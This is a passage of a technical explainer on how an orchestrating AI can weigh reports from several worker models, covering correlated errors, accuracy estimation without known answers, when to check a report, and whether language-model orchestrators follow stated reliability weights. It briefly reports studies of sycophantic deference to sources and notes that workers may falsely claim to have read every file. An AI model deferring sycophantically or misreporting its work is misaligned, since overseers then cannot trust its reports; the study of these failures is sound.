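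Choosing workers from different developers lowers correlation on average, but not reliably. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. In Kohli's panel, the figures were about 0.44 and 0.39, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different developers. The most correlated pair was Claude and Gemini.

The orchestrator can also vary the evidence, for example by having one worker read the code, another run it and a third check the logs. In the simple model in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026), agents that all receive the same input have errors with a correlation of 1. If half of each agent's error comes from public evidence and half from evidence only it has, the correlation falls to 0.5. These figures follow from the model's assumptions rather than from measurements. Different sources would also have helped with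 the missing legal documents, which switching to another AI model could not supply.

To find out which workers fail together, the orchestrator can test them on items with known answers. Suppose two workers each get 50 of 200 items wrong, and they fail together on 30. Independent errors would produce only 12.5 joint failures. The correlation is

*r* = (0.15 − 0.25²) / (0.25 × 0.75) = 0.47

where 0.15 is the share of items that both got wrong. Kohli's estimate of the effective number settled after about 200 items. The test items should resemble the real work, because the correlations Huang and colleagues measured varied widely between question sets. Σ-Mem, the memory system described earlier, keeps a running record of how workers' successes and failures are related, alongside each worker's own history. Like a track record, this measurement needs known answers, not agreement with the majority.

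The orchestrator can then discount workers that fail together. A rule of thumb based on the effective-number formula is to divide each worker's weight by 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*, where *n* is the number of workers in its group and *r* is the correlation between them. Suppose three copies of one model, with a correlation of 0.8, disagree with two unrelated workers of the same accuracy. The copies get 3/2.6 = 1.15 votes in total and lose to the other workers' two votes, although they would have won a majority vote.

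Such discounts can't add information that the panel lacks. Weighting Kohli's nine judges by accuracy raised the result only from 72.0% to 72.2%. Weights based on the correlations between every pair of judges helped on one set of questions but did worse than a majority vote on another, probably because the estimates were noisy. Changing the panel may be more useful. In panels of five or seven, Li and colleagues replaced one or two of the strongest models, whose errors overlapped, with weaker but less similar ones. Their measure of diversity rose by 25 to 56%, but accuracy rose by only 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points.

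### Where agreement still helps

Agreement is stronger evidence when there are more ways to be wrong. Take two independent workers that are each right 60% of the time. On a yes-or-no question, an answer they share is right 69% of the time. On a question with a numerical answer, where mistakes scatter evenly over 100 wrong values, an answer they share is right 99.6% of the time.

The vote shares that Huang and colleagues measured fit this pattern. Averaged over the five forms of communication, vote share had an AUROC of 0.83 on school math problems and 0.82 on trivia questions with free-form answers, but only 0.62 on the multiple-choice questions in MMLU-Pro. When workers did not communicate, the winning answer on the math problems was right more often than its vote share suggested, because the wrong votes were split among many answers. An orchestrator that treats 40% agreement as a 40% chance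 of being right would check far too many of these answers.

Workers can make the same error even when a question is open-ended. The TruthfulQA questions were open-ended, but a popular misconception gives many workers the same wrong answer. Agreement on forecasts about a task can mislead in the same way. The matching predictions of the coding agents studied by Kaddour and colleagues were mostly wrong.

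Running one model several times can also help if the model reasons before it answers, because different lines of reasoning can go wrong in different places. In the companion study to the Fermi experiments, going from one agent to thirty raised accuracy by 7.2 and 2.8 percentage points for the two models that reasoned first. For the eleven that answered immediately, accuracy changed by at most 1.0 percentage point in either direction.

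Disagreement is a useful warning even in a highly correlated panel. When Kohli's nine judges disagreed, the majority answer was right only 63.1% of the time, compared with 90.9% when they were unanimous. An orchestrator that can check only some answers should therefore check mostly split votes, plus a random sample of unanimous ones, because a mistake shared by the whole panel produces no disagreement.

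## Estimating reliability without an answer key

Track records and tests for shared errors both need known answers, which an orchestrator sometimes lacks. For example, it may have five workers sort 2,000 customer complaints by cause, with nobody available to check the labels. It can still learn about the workers from how often they agree, because workers that are usually right will often agree with each other. If their errors are independent, the pattern of agreement can be enough to estimate each worker's accuracy.

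### Guess, score, reweight, repeat

The standard method comes from medical statistics. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) estimates how often observers make mistakes in patient records when nobody knows the true entries. The method guesses the true answers from the observers' answers, scores each observer against the guesses, uses the scores to improve the guesses, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. The general technique is called expectation-maximization (EM).

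This example has four workers and five yes-or-no questions. The last three columns give the probability that W and X, who always agree, are right.

| Question | W | X | Y | Z | First guess | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | 100% | 99% | 99.8% |
| 2 | no | no | no | no | 100% | 99% | 99.8% |
| 3 | yes | yes | yes | no | 75% | 94% | 99.3% |
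| 4 | no | no | yes | no | 75% | 94% | 99.3% |
| 5 | yes | yes | no | no | 50% | 75% | 97.6% |

The first guess at each answer's probability is its share of the votes. A worker's score is the average probability of the answers it gave. For W and X this is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0.75 + 0.5)/5 = 80%. Y disagreed with the other three on question 4, so its score is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0.25 + 0.5)/5 = 70%. Z also scores 70%.

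The log-odds vote uses these scores as accuracies. An accuracy of 80% gives odds of 4, and 70% gives odds of 2.33. On question 5, the odds in favor of W and X are (4 × 4)/(2.33 × 2.33) = 2.9 to 1, or a 75% probability, which breaks the tie.

Round 2 scores the workers against the new probabilities. W and X rise to 92%, and Y and Z fall to 65%. The odds on question 5 become 41 to 1. With more rounds, the scores approach 100% for W and X and 60% for Y and Z. Five questions are too few to make these figures reliable, but the arithmetic is the same for 2,000.

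The example gives each worker a single accuracy. Dawid and Skene's full model instead estimates each worker's table of right and wrong answers, described earlier, which has 12 free numbers when there are four options. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) also lists an intermediate version with one accuracy per true answer.

### Why it takes three workers

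Two workers are not enough to estimate each one's accuracy, because they provide only one agreement rate. Workers with accuracies of 90% and 80% agree on 74% of yes-or-no questions (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), as do workers with accuracies of 98% and 75%.

A third worker adds two more agreement rates, which makes three equations for three unknowns. If *s* = 2*p* − 1 measures how far a worker's accuracy *p* lies above chance, two workers with independent errors agree at a rate of (1 + *s*₁*s*₂)/2. If the three pairs agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of questions, the products of their *s* values are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. For the worker in the first two pairs, *s*² = 0.48 × 0.32/0.24 = 0.64, so *s* = 0.8 and the accuracy is 90%. The other two workers are 80% and 70% accurate.

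However, *s* = −0.8 also solves the equation. Three workers with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same agreement rates, so on yes-or-no questions the orchestrator has to assume the workers are mostly better than chance. The version in *SkillAggregation* (2024) includes this assumption by starting every accuracy estimate at a random value between 50% and 100%.

With three or more options, the assumption is unnecessary. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* proves that the votes determine each worker's accuracy if errors are independent and evenly spread over the wrong options, and at least three workers have an accuracy different from chance. Workers above chance cluster on one option, whereas workers below chance avoid one option and scatter over the rest. With only two options, these patterns look the same.

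An orchestrator with only two workers needs some known answers to estimate how reliable each worker is. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) had two models classify code comments and used 400 human-labeled comments to set the starting estimates.

### A shared mistake looks like skill

W and X scored highest because they agreed with each other on everything. They may both be very accurate, but the method would give them the same scores if they were two copies of one model, in which case their agreement would not be evidence of accuracy.

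This can greatly reduce accuracy, as in a larger team of five workers answering yes-or-no questions. Three are copies that always give the same answer and are right 60% of the time. The other two are independent and right 90% of the time. The copies have three of the five votes, so the first guess favors their answer on every question. With each round, the copies' scores rise toward 100%, while the scores of the two good workers approach 58%, the rate at which they agree with the copies. The final answers are right 60% of the time, compared with 92% for an orchestrator that knew the true accuracies and counted the copies as one worker.

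Correlated errors can change which answer is most probable, according to work cited in *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026). In Kohli's panel of nine models, the Dawid-Skene method was right on 70.7% of items and a majority vote on 72.0%. Independent models with the same error patterns would have reached about 94%. Across four datasets, neither Dawid-Skene nor weighting models by their true accuracies closed more than 11% of the gap to independent models.

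### A jury of nine small models

*A Jury, Not an Electorate* reports a more favorable test. Nine open models with at most 3 billion parameters answered 1,560 questions, 120 of them school math problems and the rest multiple-choice. The method used the simplest version of the statistical model, with one accuracy per worker. It estimated the accuracies on half the questions, without the correct answers, and then combined the workers' votes on the other half.

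The researchers also varied how much of each model's output the vote could use. In the simplest setting, each model gave one answer. In the most detailed setting, each model was sampled eight times, and its weight was divided among its answers according to how often each appeared. A model that answered B five times and C three times gave five-eighths of its weight to B and three-eighths to C.

| Input from each model | Equal weights | Weights from known answers | Weights from agreement |
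|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 63.0% | 73.0% | 72.3% |
| Most frequent of eight answers | 63.1% | 73.4% | 74.7% |
| All eight answers | 71.4% | 76.2% | 76.9% |

Keeping all eight answers added 8.4 points over a plain majority vote, and weighting the models added another 5.5. Weights estimated from agreement did about as well as weights estimated from known answers. The difference was 0.6 points, with a 95% interval of −0.6 to 2.0 that accounts for refitting the weights on different questions.

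The best single model, Qwen2.5-3B, was right on 75.0% of questions, so the jury gained about two points by running nine models instead of one. With only one answer per model, the jury did worse than Qwen alone. Most of the gain came from the math problems, where Qwen was weak and the jury beat it by 20 points. Sending math to OLMo-2-1B, the best model for it, and everything else to Qwen would have scored 76.3% with one model call per question. But that rule requires knowing which model is good at what, and the jury worked without any known answers.

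The researchers found that when two of their models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time if they came from the same family and 44% if they didn't. Both rates are 10 to 12 points above what independent errors would produce. They are also well below the 60% and 87% found in the studies of HELM models and Colombian law, so this pool was an easier case than a panel of strong models would be.

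They then added a *lure* to the method, a wrong answer that can attract several models at once. This changed almost nothing with one answer per model, and lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 0.6 points with all eight answers. A popular wrong answer produces much the same pattern of votes as a popular right one, so the votes contain little information that a more elaborate model could use to tell them apart.

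### Collapsed estimates and false certainty

The repeated rounds can also settle on a bad solution. *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods for Crowdsourcing Quality* (2018) notes that the method finds only a locally optimal estimate, so the result can depend on the first guess. With one answer from each of the nine models, the jury worked when every accuracy estimate started at 60%. When they all started at 30%, it rated the strongest models as unreliable, and the vote was right less than 10% of the time. This bad solution fitted the votes better than the good one, so an orchestrator that tried several starting points and kept the best fit would have chosen it.

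Small teams were the most likely to collapse. When the method counted a model's eight answers as a single piece of evidence, 58 of the 84 possible teams of three collapsed, with an average accuracy of 16%. The method had estimated that all three models were usually wrong, so it picked the answers with the least support. Counting the eight answers as eight pieces of evidence prevented this in every team tested from the usual starting point.

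The orchestrator can detect a collapse without known answers by comparing the results with a plain vote. In one test, collapsed juries agreed with the most popular answer on 17% of questions, compared with 67% for the other juries. An alarm triggered by agreement below 40% caught 54 of the 58 collapses and raised two false alarms among the other 26 juries. The alarm would miss a bloc of agents that share a mistake, since the most popular answer would then be the bloc's.

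Even a good solution gives overconfident probabilities. The jury was on average 99.1% confident in its answers, but only 76.9% of them were correct. An orchestrator that accepts any answer with confidence above 80% would therefore accept nearly all of them unless it first corrected the probabilities.

### The surprisingly popular answer

Repeated scoring can't identify the right answer when most workers make the same mistake and only a minority are correct. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) describes a way to do this with people. Each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer, and the method selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

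The main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because it is a large and famous city. The capital is Harrisburg, and those who know this also know that most people will get it wrong. People who say yes expect almost everyone to agree. The average prediction for "yes" is therefore very high, the actual share falls short of it, and "no" wins. Weighting by confidence wouldn't have helped because both groups were about equally confident.

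Across 490 questions, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. It cut errors by 48% on state capitals but by only 14% on general knowledge, where the predicted votes were mostly close to an even split. The theoretical guarantee assumes ideal respondents, and the rule can't find an answer that the available evidence doesn't support.

Ai and colleagues adapted the rule to language models. Instead of asking the models for predictions, they calculated them from how often each model gives a certain answer when another model gives a certain answer, averaged over all questions. This version did worse than a majority vote in their simulations, and they prove that it gives the right answer a smaller expected lead than a majority vote does when errors are independent. They argue that language models have less of the systematic bias that the rule exploits in people. A simpler reason is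 that the Harrisburg voters knew that particular question would fool the others, and an average over all questions can't capture that. Asking models for their own predictions might work better, but Ai and colleagues didn't test this.

In their example, two workers are always right and two guess on yes-or-no questions. When the good workers say yes and both guessers say no, the vote is tied. The good workers always agree, so each one's "yes" predicts the other's, which raises the expected number of "yes" votes to 2.33. The actual number is 2, so "no" is surprisingly popular and wins.

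The *inverse* rule of Ai and colleagues compares the actual number of "yes" votes with the number expected if every worker had given the opposite answer. The expected number is 1.67 and the actual number is 2, so "yes" wins. With two options, this amounts to adding the predicted votes to the actual ones instead of subtracting them. The rule therefore favors answers from workers that usually agree with each other. This helps when they agree because they are good, but the rule would equally favor two copies of a mediocre model.

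### Results on real questions

Ai and colleagues also used the agreement rates to estimate accuracies for the log-odds vote, in two ways. The first finds the accuracies that best reproduce the agreement rates, much like the three equations above. The second scores each model against the inverse rule's answers, which is like one round of Dawid and Skene's method with a better first guess. The two gave identical results for a team of GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4, so the table shows them together. In UltraFeedback, the models judge which of two responses is better; in MMLU, they answer four-option exam questions; and in ARMMAN, they predict whether a mother in India will listen to an automated health message.

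| Method | UltraFeedback | MMLU | ARMMAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.2% | 89.3% | 85.2% |
| Surprisingly popular | 72.3% | 88.3% | 84.6% |
| Inverse rule | 73.3% | 90.0% | 85.8% |
| Dawid-Skene | 73.1% | 90.1% | 85.5% |
| Estimated log-odds weights | 73.7% | 90.4% | 85.8% |
| Best single model | 73.1% | 91.0% | 85.3% |

The estimated weights beat the majority vote by 0.5 to 1.5 points. They beat the best single model by about half a point on two datasets but scored lower than it on MMLU. Without known answers, an orchestrator has no sure way to tell which model is best, so the majority vote is the fairer comparison. However, using the best model alone would have taken only a quarter of the calls.

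Larger gains appeared in teams with weak members. Across 48 combinations of team and dataset, the biggest improvement over a majority vote was 14.2 points, from 70.1% to 84.3% on ARMMAN. All four teams that combined Phi-4 with the older GPT-3.5 scored the same 84.3%, whichever Qwen and Llama models joined them, so Phi-4's weight was probably large enough to decide the answers alone.

Ai and colleagues also examined the 13,886 MMLU questions on which at least two of the four strong models chose the same wrong option. The majority vote was right on 17.2% of these, the inverse rule on 18.7% and the estimated weights on 24.8%. About nine-tenths of the weights' total gain on MMLU came from these questions. Still, the weights did no better on them than random guessing, which would have been right 25% of the time.

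The choice of estimator seems to matter little. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* ran both of Ai and colleagues' estimators on its own multiple-choice questions, with one answer per model. The estimators scored 71.3% and 71.6%, compared with 72.4% for the jury. These differences could be due to chance.

All the models in these favorable tests are small or old. The strongest is a 2024 version of GPT-4o. On Kohli's panel, which included newer models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the Dawid-Skene method did slightly worse than counting votes. Nobody has shown that estimating accuracy from agreement helps with the strongest models of late 2026, whose remaining errors may well overlap more.

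### When to use it, and how to check it

The method suits work like the 2,000 complaints, where several workers answer many comparable items from a short list of options and checking an answer takes a lot of work. If the orchestrator can run a test, it should build a track record from the results instead. If it gives each subtask to a single worker, there is no agreement to analyze. Long reports and code rarely match word for word, so the orchestrator would first have to break them into separate claims, such as whether an endpoint checks permissions.

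A single accuracy per worker also makes sense only if the items are similar enough. In the jury experiment, Qwen was right on 76.5% of multiple-choice questions and 57.5% of math problems. Estimating accuracies separately for each kind of task raised the jury's result from 76.9% to 77.3%.

Before relying on the estimates, the orchestrator should get correct answers for a small random sample, perhaps 50 to 100 items, and compare each worker's accuracy on the sample with its estimated accuracy. In the example with three copies, the method puts their accuracy near 100%, but they would get only about 30 of 50 labeled items right, a gap too large to plausibly be due to chance.

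A labeled sample can also correct estimates that are too high or too low overall. When *A Jury, Not an Electorate* tested Ai and colleagues' two estimators, both ranked the nine models almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.97 with the true ranking) but overestimated every model, by 14 and 10 percentage points on average. The labeled items can then stay in the data with their answers fixed, so that every later round scores the workers partly against known answers.

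## Deciding whether to accept, check or redo a single report

Most delegated subtasks go to one worker, so the orchestrator has no other answers to weigh against the report. It can then use the worker's reliability only to decide whether to accept the report, check it, or give the subtask to another worker.

### When a check pays

Let *p* be the probability that the report is right. If a check always finds an error, and fixing the error costs nothing, the orchestrator should check when

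(1 − *p*) × loss from an error > cost of checking

Suppose an error costs $20 and a check costs $4. If a worker states 90% confidence and that figure is accurate, accepting its report has an expected loss of 0.1 × $20 = $2. This is less than the cost of a check, so the orchestrator should accept. If the worker's past outcomes show that its "90%" means 60%, the expected loss is 0.4 × $20 = $8, and the orchestrator should check the report instead of taking the 90% literally. If an error cost only $5, the expected loss at 60% would be $2, and the orchestrator should accept.

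Fixing an error usually costs something, and real checks miss errors. Suppose the orchestrator can give the subtask to a stronger worker, which costs 7 and always produces a right answer. It can also use a flawed check that catches 60% of errors and wrongly rejects 10% of right reports. Both checks cost 4, and any rejected report goes to the stronger worker. The table shows the expected total cost of each choice.

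| Chance the report is right | Accept | Perfect check | Flawed check | Redo at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.0 | 4.7 | 5.9 | 7.0 |
| 60% | 8.0 | 6.8 | 9.3 | 7.0 |
| 30% | 14.0 | 8.9 | 12.8 | 7.0 |

If the report is 60% likely to be right, for example, the perfect check costs 4 plus a 40% chance of paying 7 for a redo. This check is the cheapest choice only when the report is between 57% and 69% likely to be right. Above that range the orchestrator should accept the report, and below it the orchestrator should redo the report without paying for a check first. The flawed check is never the cheapest choice at a cost of 4. If it cost 1, it would be cheaper than either accepting or redoing whenever the report was between 54% and 80% likely to be right.

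A report that passes a flawed check can still be wrong. In this example, passing raises the report's chance of being right from 60% to 77%, so the orchestrator should store 77% and not mark the report as verified. A reviewing model that searches for bugs is a flawed check. In the coding tests described earlier, it was only slightly better than chance at telling good patches from bad ones.

Redoing the work also helps less if the same model makes the second attempt, since its runs tend to fail on the same items. And the rule leaves out what each check adds to the worker's track record, so the random checks recommended earlier are still worth making.

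### Adding stated confidence to a track record

The rule needs one probability, but the orchestrator often has both a track record and a stated confidence. Bayes' rule combines them:

odds of being right = odds from the record × (how often the worker says this when right / how often it says this when wrong)

Suppose a worker succeeds on 70% of its subtasks, so the odds of success are 2.33 to 1. It says it is "sure" in 90% of its successes and 70% of its failures, so a "sure" multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.7 = 1.29. That raises them to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. When the worker doesn't say it is sure, the factor is 0.1/0.3 and the probability falls to 44%. This worker says it is sure most of the time, so we learn much more when it doesn't.

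The corrected confidence for "sure" is 75%, since that is how often the worker is right when it says so. This figure already includes the worker's overall success rate, so combining the two counts the record twice. If an orchestrator treated the 75% as fresh evidence and multiplied its odds of 3 by the record's odds of 2.33, it would get odds of 7, or 88%. With the costs in the first example, the orchestrator would then accept a report that it should check.

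The safe method is to divide the odds of the corrected confidence by the odds of the success rate in the data used to fit it. Here 3/2.33 recovers the factor of 1.29. The orchestrator can then multiply the odds from a more specific record by that factor. If the worker succeeds on half of its database changes, "sure" raises the probability that a database change is correct from 50% to 56%. This assumes that the worker says "sure" as readily on every kind of subtask.

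Repetition causes a similar error when one worker passes on another's finding. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) uses a model in which only separate observations add evidence, and each source has an unknown reliability that its record helps to estimate. If a worker has a record of seven successes and three failures, its finding doubles the odds that an answer is correct. The odds don't change further when other workers repeat that finding. If a different worker with the same record separately finds the same answer, the original odds are multiplied by 4. If the first worker makes a second, separate finding of that answer, they are multiplied by only 3.6, because both findings depend on the same uncertain reliability.

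### Predicting success while the work is under way

An orchestrator can save more by stopping a bad attempt early than by rejecting its report at the end. To do this, it needs the probability that the attempt will eventually succeed, given everything that has happened so far. Hathidara trained the household agents described earlier to state this probability at every step. The agents predict eventual success because many routes can lead to the same goal, so a single step is often neither right nor wrong in itself.

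A high AUROC for such figures doesn't prove that the agent can predict failure. Steps from successful attempts can have higher confidence because the task is easy, the attempt is going well, or of how far along the attempt is. Hathidara measured the last effect with a score that ignores the agent and ranks earlier steps above later ones. Over all steps, this score had an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.74 for the untrained agent's stated confidence. The score works because failed attempts last longer, so most late steps come from failures. Over the first three steps, its AUROC was 0.50, which is chance level, so those steps are a much fairer test of the agent's confidence.

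Comparing attempts at the same task and the same step removes the effects of task difficulty and position in the attempt. This leaves only the ability to predict how a particular attempt will turn out, which training did not improve in the household tasks.

Training did help the agent judge task difficulty earlier. AUROC at the first step, before the agent had any feedback from its actions, rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. In a small test without random sampling, the untrained agent had stated exactly 50% confidence at the first step of all 64 tasks. Each of the four versions of the reward had only one training run, and a model twice the size showed a smaller gain that could be due to chance.

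### Risk and coverage

A *risk-coverage curve* shows what an orchestrator gains by accepting only high-confidence outputs. It plots risk against coverage as the orchestrator accepts outputs in order from most to least confident. *Coverage* is the share of outputs accepted so far, and *risk* is the share of those that fail. If confidence is uninformative, the curve is flat, because the most confident outputs fail as often as the rest.

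The table gives failure rates at three points on this curve for the first three steps of Hathidara's household tasks. The range covers the four rewards. The last column shows what a perfect ranking would achieve when a fifth of the steps belong to successful attempts.

| Coverage | Before training | After training | Perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| All steps | 80% | 80–81% | 80% |
| Most confident 25% | 64% | 55–59% | 20% |
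| Most confident 10% | 51% | 34–44% | 0% |

Acting only on the most confident tenth cuts the failure rate by far more than training does. Selecting by the untrained agent's confidence lowered it from 80% to 51%, and training lowered it by another 7 to 16 points. However, with one of the better rewards, the top tenth contained only about 30% of the early steps that belonged to successful attempts, so an orchestrator that stopped everything else would have lost most of the successes.

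An orchestrator also has to read the curve at the margin. With that same reward, 61% of the steps in the top tenth and 44% of those in the top quarter belonged to successes, so only 33% of the steps between those two points did. An orchestrator that relied on the average for the top quarter would overestimate the steps it added last.

In the first example, skipping the check requires a report to be at least 80% likely to be right, and no part of this curve reaches that level. If the loss from an error were 10 instead of 20, the threshold would fall to 60%, and the top tenth would meet it on average with three of the four rewards.

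Training did not improve decisions about which whole tasks to attempt. If the agent attempted only the half of the tasks with the highest average early confidence, it succeeded on 36% of them before training and 35 to 36% afterwards. An orchestrator that can wait three steps before dropping a task may do as well with the untrained agent.

Like AUROC, the curve depends only on the order of the confidence figures. A correction that keeps their order therefore leaves the curve unchanged and helps only in choosing which point on it to use.

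### An orchestrator that keeps explicit probabilities

Papamarkou and colleagues want the orchestrator to do this kind of calculation throughout a job. A separate control layer would hold the running probability from the opening section and choose the next action, while the language models would still write the text.

In their main example, a software assistant writes a Python function from a description. One agent writes candidate code, a second retrieves similar examples, a third looks for unsafe code, and a program runs the tests. For each agent, the control layer uses past tasks to fit a statistical model that estimates, from the agent's message, the probability that the code passes every test. It then divides this probability by the starting probability, as above, to avoid double counting, and raises the result to the power of the agent's reliability weight.

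The probability also determines how much another opinion is worth. Suppose code has a 75% chance of passing, shipping bad code means a loss of 20, and running the full tests means a loss of 4. Shipping now has an expected loss of 5, so running the tests is better. The orchestrator could first ask the safety checker from the opening section, which approves 90% of passing code and 45% of failing code. If the checker approved, the probability would rise to 86% and the orchestrator could ship with an expected loss of 2.9. If it rejected the code, the orchestrator would run the tests. The average loss falls from 4 to 3.1, so the checker's opinion is worth 0.9. If the code already had a 95% chance of passing, the same opinion would be worth only 0.06, because it would rarely change the decision and would save little when it did.

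The proposed method lowers an agent's reliability weight as its total prediction loss grows, summed over every past task on which the orchestrator used it. This can penalize an agent for having done more work. An agent with an average loss of 0.3 over 100 tasks has a total of 30, so it would get a lower weight than a worse agent with an average of 0.6 over ten tasks, whose total is 6. Using the average loss instead would fix this.

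Papamarkou and colleagues offer design patterns, not a tested system. They concede that there is little evidence that orchestrators run by ordinary prompts do worse because they lack explicit probabilities, and that such prompts work well on short, low-stakes jobs. They expect explicit probabilities to help on longer jobs, where uncertainty accumulates and mistakes have worse consequences.

Prompts for deciding whether to accept a report can be very simple. *AOrchestra* (2026), a system that creates subagents as it needs them, gives its main agent the rule "If a result looks correct and was verified, trust it and complete". The rule doesn't include a threshold or the consequences of being wrong, so the model has to determine both.

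### Turning reports into probabilities

The most obvious objection is that nobody knows how likely a given message would be if the work were right or wrong. Papamarkou and colleagues answer that the orchestrator can learn this from its logs, and can weaken the updates while the estimates are poor. Learning from logs works for a simple signal such as "sure", but even then it takes a lot of data. With 100 outcomes and a 70% success rate, only 30 are failures, so the share of failures in which the worker said "sure" is uncertain by about 17 percentage points either way. The 75% in the earlier example could then be anything from 71% to 80%. Free text varies far more than one word, and the old estimates become less relevant when the model or workload changes.

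A language model can supply the missing numbers. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) describes LEAP, a method in which the model gives a likelihood for each piece of evidence and a fixed formula computes the final probability. The formula avoids arithmetic errors, but the likelihoods are still the model's guesses and, like any other stated confidence, need to be tested against outcomes.

A single probability can't describe a long report that makes many claims. If a report makes ten independent claims and each is 95% likely to be right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 60%. The orchestrator may not need all ten, so it can split the report and apply the checking rule to each claim it intends to use. Suppose a check costs 4. A claim that every endpoint checks permissions, 90% likely to be right with a loss of 100 if wrong, has an expected loss of 10 and is worth checking. A claim about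 naming conventions, only 60% likely to be right but with a loss of 2 if wrong, has an expected loss of 0.8 and is not worth checking.

Splitting a report into claims has drawbacks. The claims often depend on the same reading of the same file, so they fail together, and a worker's record on whole subtasks may be a poor guide to whether any one claim is right. But some claims are very easy to check. For example, the orchestrator can compare a worker's claim that it read every file with the log of files it opened.

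### Whether language models follow the weights

Many orchestrators are language models, and a designer may write in the prompt that one worker is right 90% of the time and another 60%. Experiments give several reasons to doubt that the model will weight the workers' reports accordingly.

Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, told two small models that a source with a stated accuracy favored a certain answer to a four-option question, then sampled hundreds of responses per question to measure how far the answer's odds moved. Under Bayes' rule, raising the source's accuracy from 5% to 95% should multiply the effect on the odds by 361. It multiplied the effect by 4.3 in Qwen 3.5 2B and by 1.5 in Gemma 4 E2B. Both models also moved towards the suggested answer when the source was no better than chance, and even when its stated accuracy was zero. They could move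 away from an answer when told outright that it was wrong, so the failure was in using the stated accuracy.

Larger models have a related weakness when they must judge the source themselves. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 models numerical questions, then showed them a different answer attributed to a news site. Over about 670,000 trials, how much the models revised their answers had a correlation of only 0.03 with the site's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity. Bigger and newer models did no better on this measure, though the newest one tested, GPT-5, is more than a year old.

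Giving little weight to the source may be partly sensible here, because the researchers varied the claims independently of the sources, so a reliable site was as likely as an unreliable one to be given an absurd figure. It is harder to justify the models' limited use of their own ratings. When they rated each site first, the ratings were partly accurate, with a correlation of 0.41 with the researchers' measure of reliability, but the revisions only partly followed the ratings, with a correlation of 0.46. Asking for the rating first still helped.

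Irrelevant labels can affect trust too. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) found that the identities displayed for subagents change which ones orchestrators trust. They also found that orchestrators still acted on a risky report in 72.0% of cases on average when another subagent had contradicted it.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) found that four recent frontier models (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5) all adopted a source's answer more often when its stated past accuracy was higher. But the models differed greatly in how readily they changed their answers. When a credible source contradicted them, Sonnet 5 adopted its answer 98% of the time and Opus 5 27% of the time. The source was right in half of these cases. The same statement about a worker's reliability would therefore lead some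 models to give the worker's report much more weight than others would.

Prompting a model to be less deferential doesn't solve this. In the same experiments, telling models not to defer to the user also made them less willing to accept corrections from credible sources, and the two effects were closely correlated (0.87 among the frontier models). An orchestrator told to be skeptical may therefore reject good reports along with bad ones.

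*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that larger and more capable models update their beliefs more consistently with Bayes' rule. But it measures consistency by the correlation between expected and observed updates, so a model whose updates were all a tenth of the right size could still get a perfect score.

The order in which the model reads things also matters. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) showed models how their peers had answered earlier questions, then showed them the peers' answers to a new one. Small models trained only to give right answers mostly ignored the history. When the researchers made the previously reliable peer wrong and the unreliable one right, accuracy hardly changed in most tests. A model that trusted the history should have failed badly.

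The remedy was to have the model first write a profile of each peer from the history alone, then give it the profiles with the new question and answers. On coding problems, this raised the accuracy of an untrained 3-billion-parameter model from 50.0% to 75.7%. Frontier models picked out the reliable peer with a precision above 85%. In a test where three of four peers gave plausible wrong answers, Gemini 3 Flash scored 84.4% without the history and 97 or 98% with profiles. That test favored the method because the fourth peer was right on every question. With ordinary peers, the frontier models gained little, and some lost a few points.

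The alternative is to keep the weights out of the prompt and let a program apply them. Feng and colleagues compared a vote weighted by Σ-Mem's records with a central model that read the workers' answers while the same records adjusted its internal state. The vote scored 61%. Three weaker central models scored 59.9 to 60.5%, and two stronger ones scored 60.9% and 61.3%, so only the strongest beat the vote, by less than half a point. For a single report, a program can likewise compute the probability and apply the checking rule. The orchestrating model then receives an instruction to check the report and doesn't have to interpret a percentage.

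## Testing whether weighting beats uniform trust

Suppose three workers answer yes-or-no questions, and each is right 75% of the time, independently of the others. A majority vote is then right 84.4% of the time, and no weights can improve on it. The true accuracies are unknown, so the orchestrator estimates them by giving each worker 20 trial questions. By luck, the first worker gets 18 right (90%) and the other two get 13 each (65%). The log-odds weights are 2.20, 0.62 and 0.62. The first worker's weight exceeds the other two combined, so its answer always wins, and accuracy falls to 75%.

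About a third of the time, chance differences over 20 trials each give one of the three workers enough weight to outvote the other two. On average, voting with the estimated weights gives the right answer about 81% of the time, three percentage points less often than counting votes equally.

The smoothed estimate from the section on track records doesn't prevent this, because it pulls every worker towards 50%. With a prior strength of 5, the estimates become 77%, 60% and 60%, and the first worker still outweighs the other two combined. The orchestrator should instead pull the estimates towards the team's average, a method called *shrinkage*. Moving each estimate halfway to the average of 73% gives 82%, 69% and 69%, and the other two workers can again outvote the first.

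Halfway shrinkage doesn't always produce a majority vote. If the trials had given 90%, 60% and 60%, the first worker's vote would still have outweighed the other two combined, which is right if those are the true accuracies. These results differ from the earlier ones by only one answer from each of the weaker workers, so 20 trials can't reliably show which kind of team the orchestrator has.

### The forecast combination puzzle

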